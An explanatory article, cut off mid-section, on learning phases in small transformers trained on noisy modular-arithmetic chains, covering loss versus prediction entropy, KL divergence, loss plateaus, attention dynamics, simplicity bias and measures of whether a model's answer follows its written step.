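# Learning phases in small transformers, and why prediction entropy can rise while the loss falls

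## The task, the model and the two measurements

A learning phase is a stretch of training during which a neural network produces its output in one way, before further training moves it to another. Phases show up most clearly in small transformers (scaled-down versions of the networks behind today's large language models) trained on tasks with a strict structure, such as arithmetic. Such a network often reproduces the layout of its training text first, then learns an easy rule that gives mostly right answers, and later replaces that rule with a more accurate one.

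In an experiment from early 2026, researchers trained a three-layer transformer on short chains of noisy arithmetic and tracked its training loss and prediction entropy. The training loss, which measures how poorly the network predicts its training text, fell throughout. Prediction entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the possible answers, rose for a time in the middle of the run and then fell. During the rise, the network became less certain of its answers while getting better at predicting the training text. To explain this, we need to know exactly what each number measures, and on which part of the text.

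### Next-token prediction and the loss

A language model works on text that software has split into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in the arithmetic experiment, whole numbers and symbols. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To generate text, one draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

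Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In training, the right token is the one that comes next in the text. The loss for a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the next token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, and if it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. (Natural logarithms give the result in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) The loss is 0 when the right token has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks towards 0.

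Training works with the average of this quantity over many tokens, known as the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(correct token at position t | the tokens before it)

where T is the number of predictions in the average. The network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. An algorithm called gradient descent works out, for each weight, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and then shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. One such adjustment is a training step, which has nothing to do with the "step" of the arithmetic chains below.

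Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual training method, teacher forcing. After each prediction, the model receives the actual next token from the text, regardless of what it predicted, before predicting the one after it. This matters for the arithmetic experiment because the researchers compute the loss this way but compute the entropy differently.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The loss depends on which token was correct. Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities:

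H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

with the sum running over all possible tokens v. For the four-word example this comes to 1.21 nats. The largest possible value with four words is ln 4, or 1.39, which a model reaches when it gives each word a probability of 0.25; the smallest is 0, when one word has all the probability. The entropy is 1.21 whether the text continues with "all" or with "that", although the loss is about three times as high in the case of "that". A model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong token has low entropy and a very high loss.

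Whether low entropy goes with right answers in practice is therefore an empirical question. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) uses sixteen language models and four sets of test questions to examine whether a model gives the true answer a higher probability when its entropy over possible answers falls. The comparison includes models with and without special training for reasoning, since the two quantities might move together in some models and separately in others. These falls in entropy occur while a trained model works through a problem, whereas in the arithmetic experiment the entropy changes over the course of training.

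A related quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two probability distributions, P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

The KL divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is the average extra loss from predicting with the probabilities Q when the tokens occur with the probabilities P. The average loss of a model is thus the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence between the data's distribution and the model's. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy of the data, so a model that learns from partly random text will always have some loss.

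KL divergence takes a simple form in two cases that come up repeatedly with the arithmetic model. When P puts all its probability on a single token, D(P‖Q) is −ln Q(that token), which is the ordinary loss with that token treated as the correct answer. When Q is uniform over N possibilities, D(P‖Q) equals ln N − H(P), so a small divergence from uniform means high entropy. In the four-word example, the divergence from uniform is about 0.17 nats, so the model's probabilities are fairly close to even.

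### The arithmetic task

Each training example is a chain of a prompt, a step and an answer. The prompt is a × b + c or a × b − c. The step replaces a × b with its value d, leaving d + c or d − c, and the answer is the final number. The experimenters draw a, b and c at random from 0 to 96. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, so each result is the remainder after dividing by 97. Every number therefore lies between 0 and 96, and the vocabulary is only 97 number tokens and a handful of symbols.

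One such chain is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The product of 2 and 9 is 18. Subtracting 19 gives −1, which is 96 modulo 97. Larger products are already reduced modulo 97 in the step. For example, 23 × 49 = 1,127 = 11 × 97 + 60, so a chain that begins with 23 × 49 has 60 as its d. Every chain is eleven tokens long (five for the prompt, one for an arrow, three for the step, one for another arrow and one for the answer), followed by an end-of-text marker.

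A model can compute the chain's answer from the prompt, which takes two operations on three numbers, or from the step, which takes one operation on two numbers. There are also far more possible prompts (1,825,346, from 97³ combinations of numbers times two signs) than possible steps (18,818). In a correct chain, the prompt and the step lead to the same answer, so a model with perfect accuracy could be using the prompt, the step or some combination, and accuracy on correct chains can't distinguish these possibilities.

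### Noise in the prompt and in the step

The experimenters separate these possibilities by writing the chains out correctly and then corrupting some of them. Prompt noise, ε1, is the probability that a random number replaces a number in the prompt. Step noise, ε2, is the probability that a random number replaces d in the step.

Suppose that prompt noise turns the 9 of the example into 40. The chain becomes

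2 × 40 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The prompt now implies 80 − 19, or 61, while the step still implies 96. Suppose instead that the prompt stays as it was and step noise turns 18 into 55:

2 × 9 − 19 → 55 − 19 → 96

Now the step implies 36 and the prompt implies 96.

The final number is 96 every time because the target answer always comes from the uncorrupted prompt, and the noise never changes that answer. A pupil's mistake in an intermediate step would normally carry through to the result, but here the correct answer follows even a corrupted step. When the prompt is corrupted, the expression that would justify the answer no longer appears in the text, and only the intermediate step still leads to the answer.

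Both of the corrupted examples are conflicting chains, in which the prompt and the step imply different answers. Such chains show how the model arrives at its predictions. If the text reads 2 × 9 − 19 → 55 − 19 →, a model that puts most of its probability on 36 has computed the answer from the step, while one that puts most of it on 96 has used the prompt.

In the configuration that produces all four learning phases, ε1 is 0.01 and ε2 is 0.1. If the two kinds of corruption are independent, about 89.1% of the chains are clean, 9.9% have only a corrupted step, 0.9% have only a corrupted prompt, and 0.1% have both. (The true share of errors is slightly lower, because a random replacement matches the original number once in 97 times.) A model that always computes the answer from the step, which is the easier computation, would therefore be right on about 90% of chains, and a model that always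 computes it from the prompt would be right on about 99%. The experimenters also trained models with equal noise in both places (0.1 and 0.1) and with the noisier part reversed (0.1 in the prompt, 0.01 in the step), which changes the benefit of each way of computing the answer.

### The model and its training

The model is a small standard transformer with three layers. Each layer contains an attention mechanism, through which the computation at one token can draw on earlier tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Each attention mechanism has two heads, which can draw on different tokens at the same time. The model has a width of 128, meaning that it represents each token by 128 numbers, and the feedforward networks expand these to 512 internally. These dimensions give roughly 600,000 weights, compared with billions in a large language model.

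The training set consists of 2,000,000 chains. The network trained for 62,500 steps on batches of 512 chains, a total of 32 million chains, or sixteen passes through the set. If all numbers and both signs are equally likely, two million random draws cover only about two thirds of the possible prompts. Many new prompts drawn in the same way will be missing from the training set, so a model that had only memorized its examples would fail on them.

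The optimizer was AdamW, a widely used form of gradient descent that adapts the size of the change to each weight and pulls the weights slightly towards zero. The learning rate, which scales every change, was 0.001 throughout. Training and measuring one model took about 50 minutes on a single graphics processor. Much of the appeal of such experiments is that they need little computing time, so researchers can repeat them with other noise levels, other moduli and deeper networks to see which results still hold.

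### Where the two measurements apply

The loss covers six of the eleven tokens, from the first arrow to the answer. In the clean example these are →, 18, −, 19, → and 96. The prompt is random, so there would be little point in training the model to predict it. The six tokens vary widely in difficulty. The arrows are always in the same places, and the model can copy the step's sign and number c from the prompt, but 18 and 96 require arithmetic. The training loss is an average over all six, so it can fall when the model improves on any of them.

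Prediction entropy concerns the answer token alone. The experimenters give the model a set of test prompts, let it generate the step itself, and then record the probabilities it assigns to the 97 possible answers. For n test prompts, the prediction entropy is

H = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v | promptᵢ, stepᵢ) ln p(v | promptᵢ, stepᵢ)

where stepᵢ is the step that the model generated for prompt i, and v runs over the numbers from 0 to 96. The value lies between 0, for complete certainty about every answer, and ln 97, or 4.57 nats, for an even spread over all the numbers.

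The two curves differ in their formulas and also in the step that precedes each prediction. With teacher forcing, the loss reflects predictions that follow the step in the training data, corrupted or not. The entropy reflects predictions that follow the model's own step, which may also be wrong. A network trained on text in which one d in ten is random will produce wrong numbers at roughly that rate when one samples from its probabilities, so the average entropy includes some conflicting chains. Entropy can rise at the answer token while the loss averaged over six tokens falls, and the two measures can diverge even at the answer token alone.

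The experimenters use KL divergence to identify the rule behind the model's answers. They compare the model's probabilities with three reference distributions: one with all the probability on the answer that the step implies, one with all of it on the answer that the prompt implies, and a uniform distribution over all 97 numbers. They calculate the divergence from uniform on conflicting chains only. The reference with the smallest divergence best describes the model at that moment. The experimenters' notation puts the model's probabilities first, as P. With a one-number reference as Q, the divergence would be infinite whenever the model put any probability on another number, so the actual calculation must either reverse the order or smooth the reference a little. The comparison keeps its meaning either way, but the exact heights of the curves depend on such choices, so their rises and falls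 are safer to interpret.

### Checkpoints and the four phases

To study how a network changes during training, researchers need to examine it at many points. A checkpoint is a copy of the model, with all its weights, saved at one of these points. Anyone with the copy can run, test or inspect the model as if training had stopped there.

Several developers publish checkpoints of much larger models. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses Pythia-1.4B, a language model that the research group EleutherAI released with 154 checkpoints from a single training run. These are the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step after that. The analysis uses 19 of them, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so it samples early training far more densely than it would if the checkpoints were evenly spaced across the run. *What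 do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, which the researchers expected to be enough to show the order in which simple skills appear. No such study can directly observe a phase that begins and ends between two checkpoints.

A checkpoint can also differ from a finished model that has had the same amount of training. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with separate models from complete runs of 20 and 40 billion. The checkpoints did consistently worse, both on general tasks and on mathematical reasoning. Large models usually train with a learning-rate schedule fitted to the planned length of the run, and a checkpoint from the middle has not been through the end of that schedule. The arithmetic model has a constant learning rate, so its checkpoint at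 10,000 training steps is the same as the final model from a 10,000-step run with the same data and random seed.

On the basis of these measurements the experimenters divide the main run into four phases.

| Phase | Name |
|---|---|
| 0 | Format following |
| 1 | Stepwise reasoning |
| 2 | Mixed reasoning |
| 3 | Skip-step reasoning |

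## Format and other easy parts are learned first

Wang, Alazali and Zhong describe the arithmetic experiment in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026). In Phase 0 (format following), the model learns to put signs and arrows in the right places. To measure this, they give the model a test prompt, let it generate the rest of the chain, and calculate a format score, which is how often a sign or an arrow appears where one belongs. In the run with 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise, the score rose from 0 to 1 within the first 1,000 training steps.

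The phase may actually be much shorter. Wang and colleagues measured only every 1,000 training steps, and Phase 0 was already over at the first measurement after the start. By then the model had completed 1.6% of the run and seen 512,000 chains, about a quarter of the training set. Measurements this far apart can't show whether the score rose smoothly or in jumps, or whether the arithmetic had begun to improve before the layout was perfect.

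### Why the layout is easy

The last two tokens determine what kind of token comes next. After an arrow or a sign, the next token is always a number. After a number, the next token is an arrow if a sign came before the number, and a sign if an arrow did. This rule holds in every training chain because noise only replaces numbers with other numbers.

To copy the exact sign and the value of c from the prompt, the model has to look back four places. In

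2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

the minus signs are the fourth and eighth tokens, and the two 19s are the fifth and ninth. Noise affects only a, b and d, so the copies are always exact. The transformer represents positions through the distances between tokens (a method called rotary positional embedding), which suits a rule such as "repeat the token four places back". Whether the network actually uses this rule is unknown.

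The model has to calculate the remaining parts, d and the answer. For d alone, it has to learn the product modulo 97 for each of the 9,409 possible pairs of a and b.

A model can eliminate about two thirds of its initial loss by learning the easy tokens, without doing any arithmetic. The vocabulary has 101 tokens, so a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 101, or 4.62 nats, at every position. Suppose it then learns only the layout. The arrows add nothing to the loss, the sign adds ln 2 (0.69), and each of the three numbers adds ln 97 (4.57), so the average over the six tokens drops to 2.40. If the model also copies the sign and c, the average drops to 1.52, but its prediction entropy at the answer token is still 4.57 nats, the maximum for a choice among 97 numbers.

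For the same reason, a perfect format score is compatible with wrong numbers throughout. Take the chain

2 × 9 − 19 → 55 − 40 → 7

The output has every sign and arrow in place, so it gets a full format score. But d should be 18, c should be 19, and the answer doesn't follow from the prompt or the step. A plus in place of the minus would apparently also count as correct, because the definition of Phase 0 only requires a plus or a minus in the right position. The later phases differ in how the model computes the answer, which the format score doesn't measure.

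Models often learn the general form before the details in other tasks too. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) examines a transformer trained on Alchemy, a benchmark in which potions act according to hidden rules. The model first narrowed its predictions to broad sets of valid outcomes and only later predicted the exact ones.

### Partial solutions during a loss plateau

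The arithmetic measurements are too widely spaced to show what happens in the first few hundred training steps. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, examined this early period in detail, using even smaller transformers. Their main task is a moving-window sum. The model reads 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator, and then has to produce 16 outputs:

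y₁ = x₁
yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 17, for i from 2 to 16

The first output is a copy of the first input. Each later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the input at the same position and the one before it. With five numbers instead of sixteen, the input 3, 9, 14, 6, 12 gives the output 3, 12, 6, 3, 1. The first 3 is a copy, 3 + 9 is 12, 9 + 14 is 23 (which leaves 6), 14 + 6 is 20 (which leaves 3), and 6 + 12 is 18 (which leaves 1).

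The model has one layer and one attention head, and it trains on a new batch of 256 random sequences at every step. Memorizing examples therefore doesn't help it, and its training loss is practically the same as its loss on new data. The loss hardly changes between about steps 50 and 150, then drops suddenly. During this plateau, the model already gets the first output right but most of the others wrong. Gopalani and Hu call this a partial solution.

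The wrong outputs are highly repetitive. The researchers measure this with a repetition rate, the share of neighbouring outputs that are equal. If a model answers the example above with 3, 7, 7, 7, 7, three of the four neighbouring pairs match, so the rate is 0.75. Among correct outputs the rate is only about 0.06, because two neighbouring sums match only if the input numbers two places apart are the same. The untrained network also had a low rate, but it rose to about 0.8 within about 50 training steps, so the repetition comes from training.

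The model's hidden states also became more alike early in training. A hidden state is the list of numbers the model computes at each position, from which its last layer calculates the scores for the next token. The cosine similarity of two hidden states is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity between output positions, excluding the first, rose to about 0.95. Hidden states that are nearly parallel produce nearly the same scores, which explains why the model keeps writing the same token.

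Gopalani and Hu found early partial solutions or repetition in other tasks as well.

| Task | What the model produces during the plateau |
|---|---|
| Running total of a sequence, modulo 17 | A correct first output, which is a copy of the first input |
| Reordering a sequence according to instructions | The right numbers in the wrong order |
| Adding two numbers of up to four digits | A correct leading digit (0 or 1) |
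| Counting how often each number occurs in a sequence | Almost nothing but repeated tokens |

The addition result shows that what is easy for a transformer may not be easy for a person. The model writes its sums backwards, starting with the units, so the leading digit comes last. A person working in that order needs all the carries to find this digit, but it has only two possible values, and the first digits of the two numbers are often enough to predict it. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) similarly reports that transformers trained to write sums from the units upwards still learned the higher digits first, and that a model that wrote sums in the usual order learned faster overall. In simple multiplication, the models learned the digits from both ends of the number inwards. The paper's interpretation is that models first learn whichever correlations are easiest to fit, even when these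 have little to do with the method people use.

Repetition in the training data does not explain the repetitive outputs. In the running-total task, two neighbouring outputs are never equal, since every input adds something to the total. A model trained on this task did not learn to repeat neighbouring tokens, but each of its early outputs still contained only a few different numbers, and the average similarity of its hidden states reached 0.8. (The researchers measured the lack of variety as an entropy over the tokens in one output sequence. This is not the prediction entropy of the arithmetic experiment.)

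Repetition also seems particularly easy to learn. When Gopalani and Hu trained a model to write the first input sixteen times, its loss had no noticeable plateau, and a single training step raised the average similarity to about 0.5.

### Changing the attention

In the moving-window sum, each output after the first depends on two of the sixteen inputs, so the attention mechanism has to put most of its weight on those two. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of total attention weight on the correct inputs rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training. Much of this change was gradual and began during the plateau, before the loss dropped.

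This timing suggests that the model stays on the plateau until its attention is good enough, but the two changes could also have a common cause. To test this, the researchers multiplied the attention on the right inputs by 10 from the first training step. Average similarity peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95, and only briefly, and the model repeated itself less and learned the task sooner. When the same intervention began at training step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity dropped immediately. When the researchers multiplied the attention by 0.5 or 0.2 instead, the hidden states stayed nearly parallel for much longer, repetition remained high, and the model took longer to learn the task.

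In another test, the researchers took the parts that determine the attention pattern from a fully trained model, kept them fixed, and trained the remaining layers from scratch. There was no significant plateau, and the average similarity reached only about 0.45, or about 0.15 when they also transferred the weights that determine what information attention passes on. When they instead transferred the feedforward network, or the token representations and final layer, the new model still went through a long plateau with repetitive outputs and nearly parallel hidden states.

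*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds evidence from a task in which each output is the sum, modulo 2, of some of the inputs. The plateau grew longer with more inputs, but an intervention on attention removed this effect. Models with different random seeds learned the parts of the task in different orders and at different times, so the exact order in a single run may be partly due to chance.

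In these tasks, the calculation is fairly simple once the model has found the right inputs. It may be harder in the arithmetic chains, where the relevant numbers are always in the same positions but the model has to multiply modulo 97. Wang and colleagues did not alter attention during training, so it is unclear whether their model spends most of its training learning which inputs to attend to or learning to calculate.

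### The same signs in larger models

Gopalani and Hu also observed the early repetition, along with nearly parallel hidden states, in models with up to six layers, in models with several attention heads, and in models trained with a simpler form of gradient descent. Their main model uses linear attention, which omits the softmax function that normally turns attention scores into weights. The plateau was longer with softmax.

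They then tested Pythia language models, which are trained on ordinary text, in four sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each model generated eight tokens for each of 100 school science questions from ARC-Easy. Before training, the average similarity between the hidden states in the last layer was between 0.4 and 0.65. It rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many of the outputs at this stage repeated a single token, such as a line break.

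The average similarity for OLMo-2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from about 0.93 at training step 150, its earliest available checkpoint, to about 0.43 at step 600, the next checkpoint.

These are only observations, because Gopalani and Hu did not change the larger models' attention during training. Their evidence that slow attention learning prolongs the plateau comes from the small models. The test would also be harder on ordinary text, where researchers do not know in advance which earlier words the model should attend to.

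### Why attention might lag behind

Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention learning is slow. A possible reason is that attention can't improve until later parts of the network use what it selects. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, prove a version of this for a very simple transformer.

Their task is to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol, the target. The correct output is +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The model has to learn from examples which of d symbols is the target. Its output for a string w is

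f(w) = Σᵢ βᵢ γᵢ(w) − 1

where γᵢ(w) is the share of attention on symbol i. The model learns one attention weight αᵢ for each symbol, and a larger αᵢ gives that symbol a larger share. It also learns the output weights βᵢ, which determine how much the attention on each symbol adds to the output.

Suppose the target is A and the string is B A C B. The best output weights are 2 for A and 0 for all other symbols. If attention is spread evenly, A gets a quarter of it and the output is 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.5, which has the wrong sign. If all the attention is on A, the output is +1, which is correct. The model therefore needs both the right attention and the right output weights.

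Gradient descent cannot learn the two in just any order. For a string with correct output y, the gradients of the squared error are

for the output weight βᵢ: (f − y) γᵢ
for the attention weight αᵢ: (f − y) γᵢ (βᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼγⱼ)

The last bracket is the difference between one symbol's output weight and the attention-weighted average of all the output weights. If all the output weights are equal, this difference is zero. Shifting attention from one symbol to another would then leave the output unchanged, so gradient descent does not adjust the attention.

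The gradient for the output weights does not have this problem. If all weights start at zero, attention is uniform and the model outputs −1 for every string. This is correct for strings without the target, so all the corrections come from strings that contain it. The target is more common in these strings than any other symbol. With a large alphabet, one training step therefore makes its output weight about twice as large as the others, and from then on the attention gradient favours the target.

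Han and Ghoshdastidar formalize this in two theorems. They assume a single attention head, a linear output layer, no information about the order of the symbols, and a squared loss averaged over all possible strings instead of a finite sample. They also assume that training updates only one layer at a time.

According to the first theorem, one attention update from an even start is not enough, even if training then finds the best possible output weights. For any alphabet of at least nine symbols and any initial output weights, the loss stays above a fixed positive value for at least one target. In the second theorem, the model starts with all its weights at zero and receives one output update, one attention update and then further output updates. With suitable step sizes, this order brings the loss as close to zero as desired for every target. A further result extends this guarantee to finite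 samples. For a fixed accuracy, the required sample size grows roughly in proportion to d ln d.

The theorems do not cover ordinary training, which updates all layers jointly, so the evidence there is experimental. With 50 symbols, the output weights separated first. Attention began to move at about training step 31 and had nearly settled by step 127. In five of six tasks, each run with 50 random seeds, updating the output weights, then attention, then the output weights again matched joint training.

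The exception was a task in which a string must contain both of two targets. Training in the three-stage order reached 0.93 accuracy, training attention alone reached 0.94, and joint training reached 0.99. This model had four attention heads with random output weights. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads may have favoured a target from the start, so attention could learn before the output layer did. If so, the order may matter less in larger networks.

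The paper also suggests that this mechanism may help explain loss plateaus like the one in the moving-window sum. If attention improves slowly because the later layers are not yet informative, a model with trained later layers should leave the plateau sooner. But in Gopalani and Hu's experiments, described earlier, neither a trained feedforward network nor a trained final layer shortened the plateau. They tested the two in separate runs, so some layer after attention was always untrained. Fixing all the later layers at their trained values at once would be a fairer test.

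The arithmetic model has three layers and a cross-entropy loss, which puts it well outside what the theorems cover, so they can explain Phase 0 only by analogy. The layout depends on nearby tokens and a simple rule, and a model can begin to learn the layout before its attention is very selective. To predict the sign or c, the model has to attend to one particular token in the prompt. To predict the answer, it has to calculate with several numbers, which it can take from either the prompt or the written step.

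## Stepwise reasoning and the preference for the simpler rule

In Phase 1 (stepwise reasoning), the model calculates its answer from the written step. After 18 − 19, it puts most of its probability on 96, largely regardless of the prompt. In the run with 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise, the divergence between the model's probabilities and the step's answer dropped soon after the model learned the layout, and became the smallest of the three divergences. The accuracy of the final number levelled off at about 90%.

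We would expect this accuracy from the stepwise rule, since the model itself writes a random d about one time in ten. But a model that calculated from the prompt and made a mistake in one chain in ten would be just as accurate, so we can't tell from accuracy which rule the model uses.

### Why correct chains cannot reveal the rule

The problem is most obvious when the training data contains no noise. The prompt and the step then always imply the same answer, so a model can use either one, or average the two, and still reach 100% accuracy and zero loss on the answer.

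The loss on the other tokens doesn't show which rule the model uses for the answer either. The model has to multiply a and b to write the step under both rules, so its ability to multiply is no evidence that it calculates the answer from the prompt. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the rules. If a model trained on such data prefers one rule, the preference must come from the network and its training method, since the data favours neither.

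### Two definitions of faithful reasoning

Reasoning is faithful if the written step is correct and causes the answer. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness in two ways, one based on consistency and one on intervention.

The consistency check uses only what the model writes. Its main measure, the reasoning inconsistency ratio, has two versions. The first is how often a test chain with a wrong step still ends in the correct answer. The second is the share of correct answers that follow a wrong step.

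If the model receives the prompt 2 × 9 − 19 and writes 55 − 19 → 96, the step is wrong but the answer is right, so the chain raises both ratios. If it writes 55 − 19 → 36 instead, the answer follows from the step, and the chain raises neither. Different values of d always give different results for d − c, so a model that gets only d wrong and always calculates correctly from the step scores 0 on both versions.

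A model that ignores the step and is right 99% of the time would score about 0.99 on the first version. It would score only about 0.1 on the second if it wrote a wrong step in one chain out of ten. The researchers therefore divide the second ratio by the share of wrong steps when they compare noise levels. Both versions depend on the model's mistakes, and a model trained without noise makes few.

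An intervention doesn't have to wait for a mistake. The experimenters let the model write its own step, replace d with a random number, and look at the answer again. If they replace 18 with 70, the text before the answer becomes

2 × 9 − 19 → 70 − 19 →

A model that uses the step now answers 51, while one that uses the prompt still answers 96. The non-flip rate is the share of test chains in which the most probable answer stays the same:

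non-flip rate = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 if the top answer is the same before and after the replacement, otherwise 0]

A rate near 1 means the written step hardly affects the answer. Even a perfect stepwise model has an expected rate of about 0.01, because the random number matches the original d about one time in 97.

The second intervention measure, interventional distribution sensitivity (IDS), compares all 97 probabilities:

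IDS = (1/n) Σᵢ D(Pᵢ‖P̃ᵢ)

where Pᵢ contains the probabilities after the model's own step and P̃ᵢ those after the replacement. Suppose the model gives 96 a probability of 0.99 before the replacement and 0.4 afterwards, with the rest spread evenly over the other numbers both times. The top answer is still 96, so the non-flip rate registers no effect, but the divergence is 0.86 nats. IDS can thus detect a partial influence that the non-flip rate misses.

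Neither intervention measure tests whether the model's own step was correct. A model that wrote a random d every time and then calculated from it would look perfectly stepwise, so the consistency check is still necessary.

### What the model learns without noise

When Wang and colleagues trained the model on correct chains only, its non-flip rate after 62,500 training steps was close to 0. The model had learned to use the written step, although it could have reached zero loss without doing so.

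The IDS was 24.7. For a model that is almost certain of its original answer, the divergence is roughly −ln of that answer's probability after the replacement, so 24.7 nats corresponds to a probability of about two in a hundred billion. A low non-flip rate could also occur if the model responded to the conflict between the prompt and the new step by spreading its probability evenly over all 97 numbers. Its top answer would then usually change, but the IDS would be only ln 97, or 4.57. The much higher value means that the model gave the original answer almost no probability, as a model that follows the step would.

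Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that gradient descent can teach a transformer to build on its own written steps when finding paths in trees. The model receives a tree's edges in random order, along with the root at the top and a goal at the bottom, and must write the path between them.

Suppose the root 7 has the children 3 and 5, and 3 has the children 2 and 9. If the goal is 9, the backward path is 9 → 3 → 7. At each step, the model finds the edge whose child is the last node it wrote, and copies the parent. The forward path, 7 → 3 → 9, is harder because two edges lead down from 7, and neither edge alone is enough to determine which way the goal is. The model therefore has to write the backward path first and then reverse it.

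Yang and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can learn both tasks to any desired accuracy. For the backward path, which needs one attention head, the number of training steps required to bring the loss below ε is at most of the order

(mS / ηε) ln(Nm / ε)

where m is the depth of the training trees, N the number of nodes in each, S the number of available node names and η the learning rate. The forward path needs two heads, and its bound grows with 1/ε^(3/2) instead of 1/ε, again leaving out a logarithm. One head finds the next node, while the other keeps track of whether the path is still going up or has turned back down. Both results extend to trees that the model has not seen, including trees of other shapes and sizes, provided their node names come from the same set.

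The assumptions are much stricter than in the arithmetic experiment:

- All training trees are perfect binary trees of the same depth, which must be at least 3, and training averages over every possible tree of this kind.
- The lists of numbers that represent the nodes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
- All trainable weights start at zero, and the loss is the squared error.
- Training changes only where the heads attend. Yang and colleagues set the matrices that determine what the heads pass on by hand, so the model can copy from the start.
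- During training, the model always receives the correct earlier steps.

For the forward path, the trees must also be large and the learning rate small. In experiments with randomly drawn trees, the losses fell towards zero as predicted, and they also did so on 1,024 test trees whose nodes had up to three children. But the task has no noise and involves only looking up and copying, and a single layer has little opportunity to jump straight to the end of a path. The proof therefore shows that gradient descent can produce a stepwise rule, but not that it would produce one rather than a rule that skips the step.

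### The noise threshold

With noise in the data, the two rules are no longer equally accurate. To find out how much step noise the stepwise rule survives, Wang and colleagues trained a model for every combination of these levels and tested it after 62,500 training steps:

| Type of noise | Levels |
|---|---|
| Prompt noise (ε1) | 1%, 10%, 30%, 50% |
| Step noise (ε2) | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 90% |

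At each level of prompt noise, the non-flip rate and the first inconsistency ratio stayed close to 0 until step noise reached a threshold, then rose steeply. The threshold depends on the prompt noise because relying on the prompt instead of an unreliable step helps little when the prompt is also unreliable. With prompt noise of 0.5, for instance, a model that relies on the prompt is right only about half the time.

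The threshold was higher than the prompt noise, so a model could keep using the step even when the prompt was slightly more reliable and would have given a slightly lower loss. For prompt noise of 0.01, the threshold must lie between 0.01 and 0.1, because the model eventually abandons the stepwise rule in the main run, which puts that run above the threshold.

However, values near 0 don't guarantee stepwise reasoning. Both measures are also low in mixed reasoning, where the model becomes very uncertain when the prompt and the step conflict. Such a model tends to change its top answer when d changes, and it rarely gets the right answer after a wrong step. Judging by its KL divergences, the run with 10% noise in both places ended in mixed reasoning, so some of the models below the threshold may not have been stepwise.

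The exact threshold also depends on chance and the length of training. With prompt noise of 0.1, three training sets generated with different random seeds led to different phase boundaries and sometimes to different final phases. More training generally moved models towards skipping the step, so the threshold might be lower in a longer run.

### Simplicity bias

Wang and colleagues attribute the preference for the step to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to find a simpler rule before a more complex one that fits as well or better. The step requires one operation, and the prompt requires two.

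*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case of this bias. When several input features were each enough to predict the label, the networks relied only on the simplest. Randomizing the complex features left the classification score at a perfect 1.00, while randomizing the simplest feature reduced it to about 0.5, the level of guessing. This intervention resembles replacing d, and noiseless arithmetic is a similar case because the prompt and the step are each enough to determine the answer. The networks studied were not transformers, though.

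When the features are not equally reliable, both their predictivity and their availability matter. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses "predictivity" for how often a feature agrees with the label and "availability" for how easily a network can learn to use it. In the main arithmetic run, the prompt is more predictive (99% against 90%), but the step is presumably more available.

Paren's experiments use parity tasks. The input is a string of bits, about half of which matter, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among those bits is odd or even. The network has to discover which bits matter, which gets harder as the string gets longer. In one experiment, the input combined five easy but weak features, which matched the label 60% of the time, with one strong feature that always matched it. Transformers with 8,000 training examples struggled to use the strong feature when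 it was ten or more bits long, even though they fitted the training data almost perfectly. When the weak features were only two bits long, the strong feature remained learnable up to twelve bits, so the easiest distractors were not the most harmful.

In a comparison with less extreme differences, Paren combined an eight-bit feature that was right 85% of the time with another feature of six to twelve bits whose reliability varied. The transformers learned to use the more reliable feature in every case when they had at least 80,000 examples, with more training for larger datasets. Simplicity bias can therefore keep a network from ever learning a more accurate rule, but it doesn't always.

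### A harder prompt and a different order

If the gap in complexity keeps the arithmetic model with the step, a larger gap should make it tolerate more step noise. Wang and colleagues tested this with three-operator prompts and arithmetic modulo 29, for example

(3 + 5) × 7 − 10 → 27 − 10 → 17

The step still requires one operation, but the prompt now requires three. With prompt noise fixed at 0.01, the models with these prompts kept using the step at noise levels where the two-operator models no longer did. Both the inconsistency ratio and the non-flip rate supported this.

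A second control concerns position. The step is closer to the answer than the prompt is, so the model might use it for that reason alone. The researchers therefore trained another model on noiseless chains in which the two expressions had changed places:

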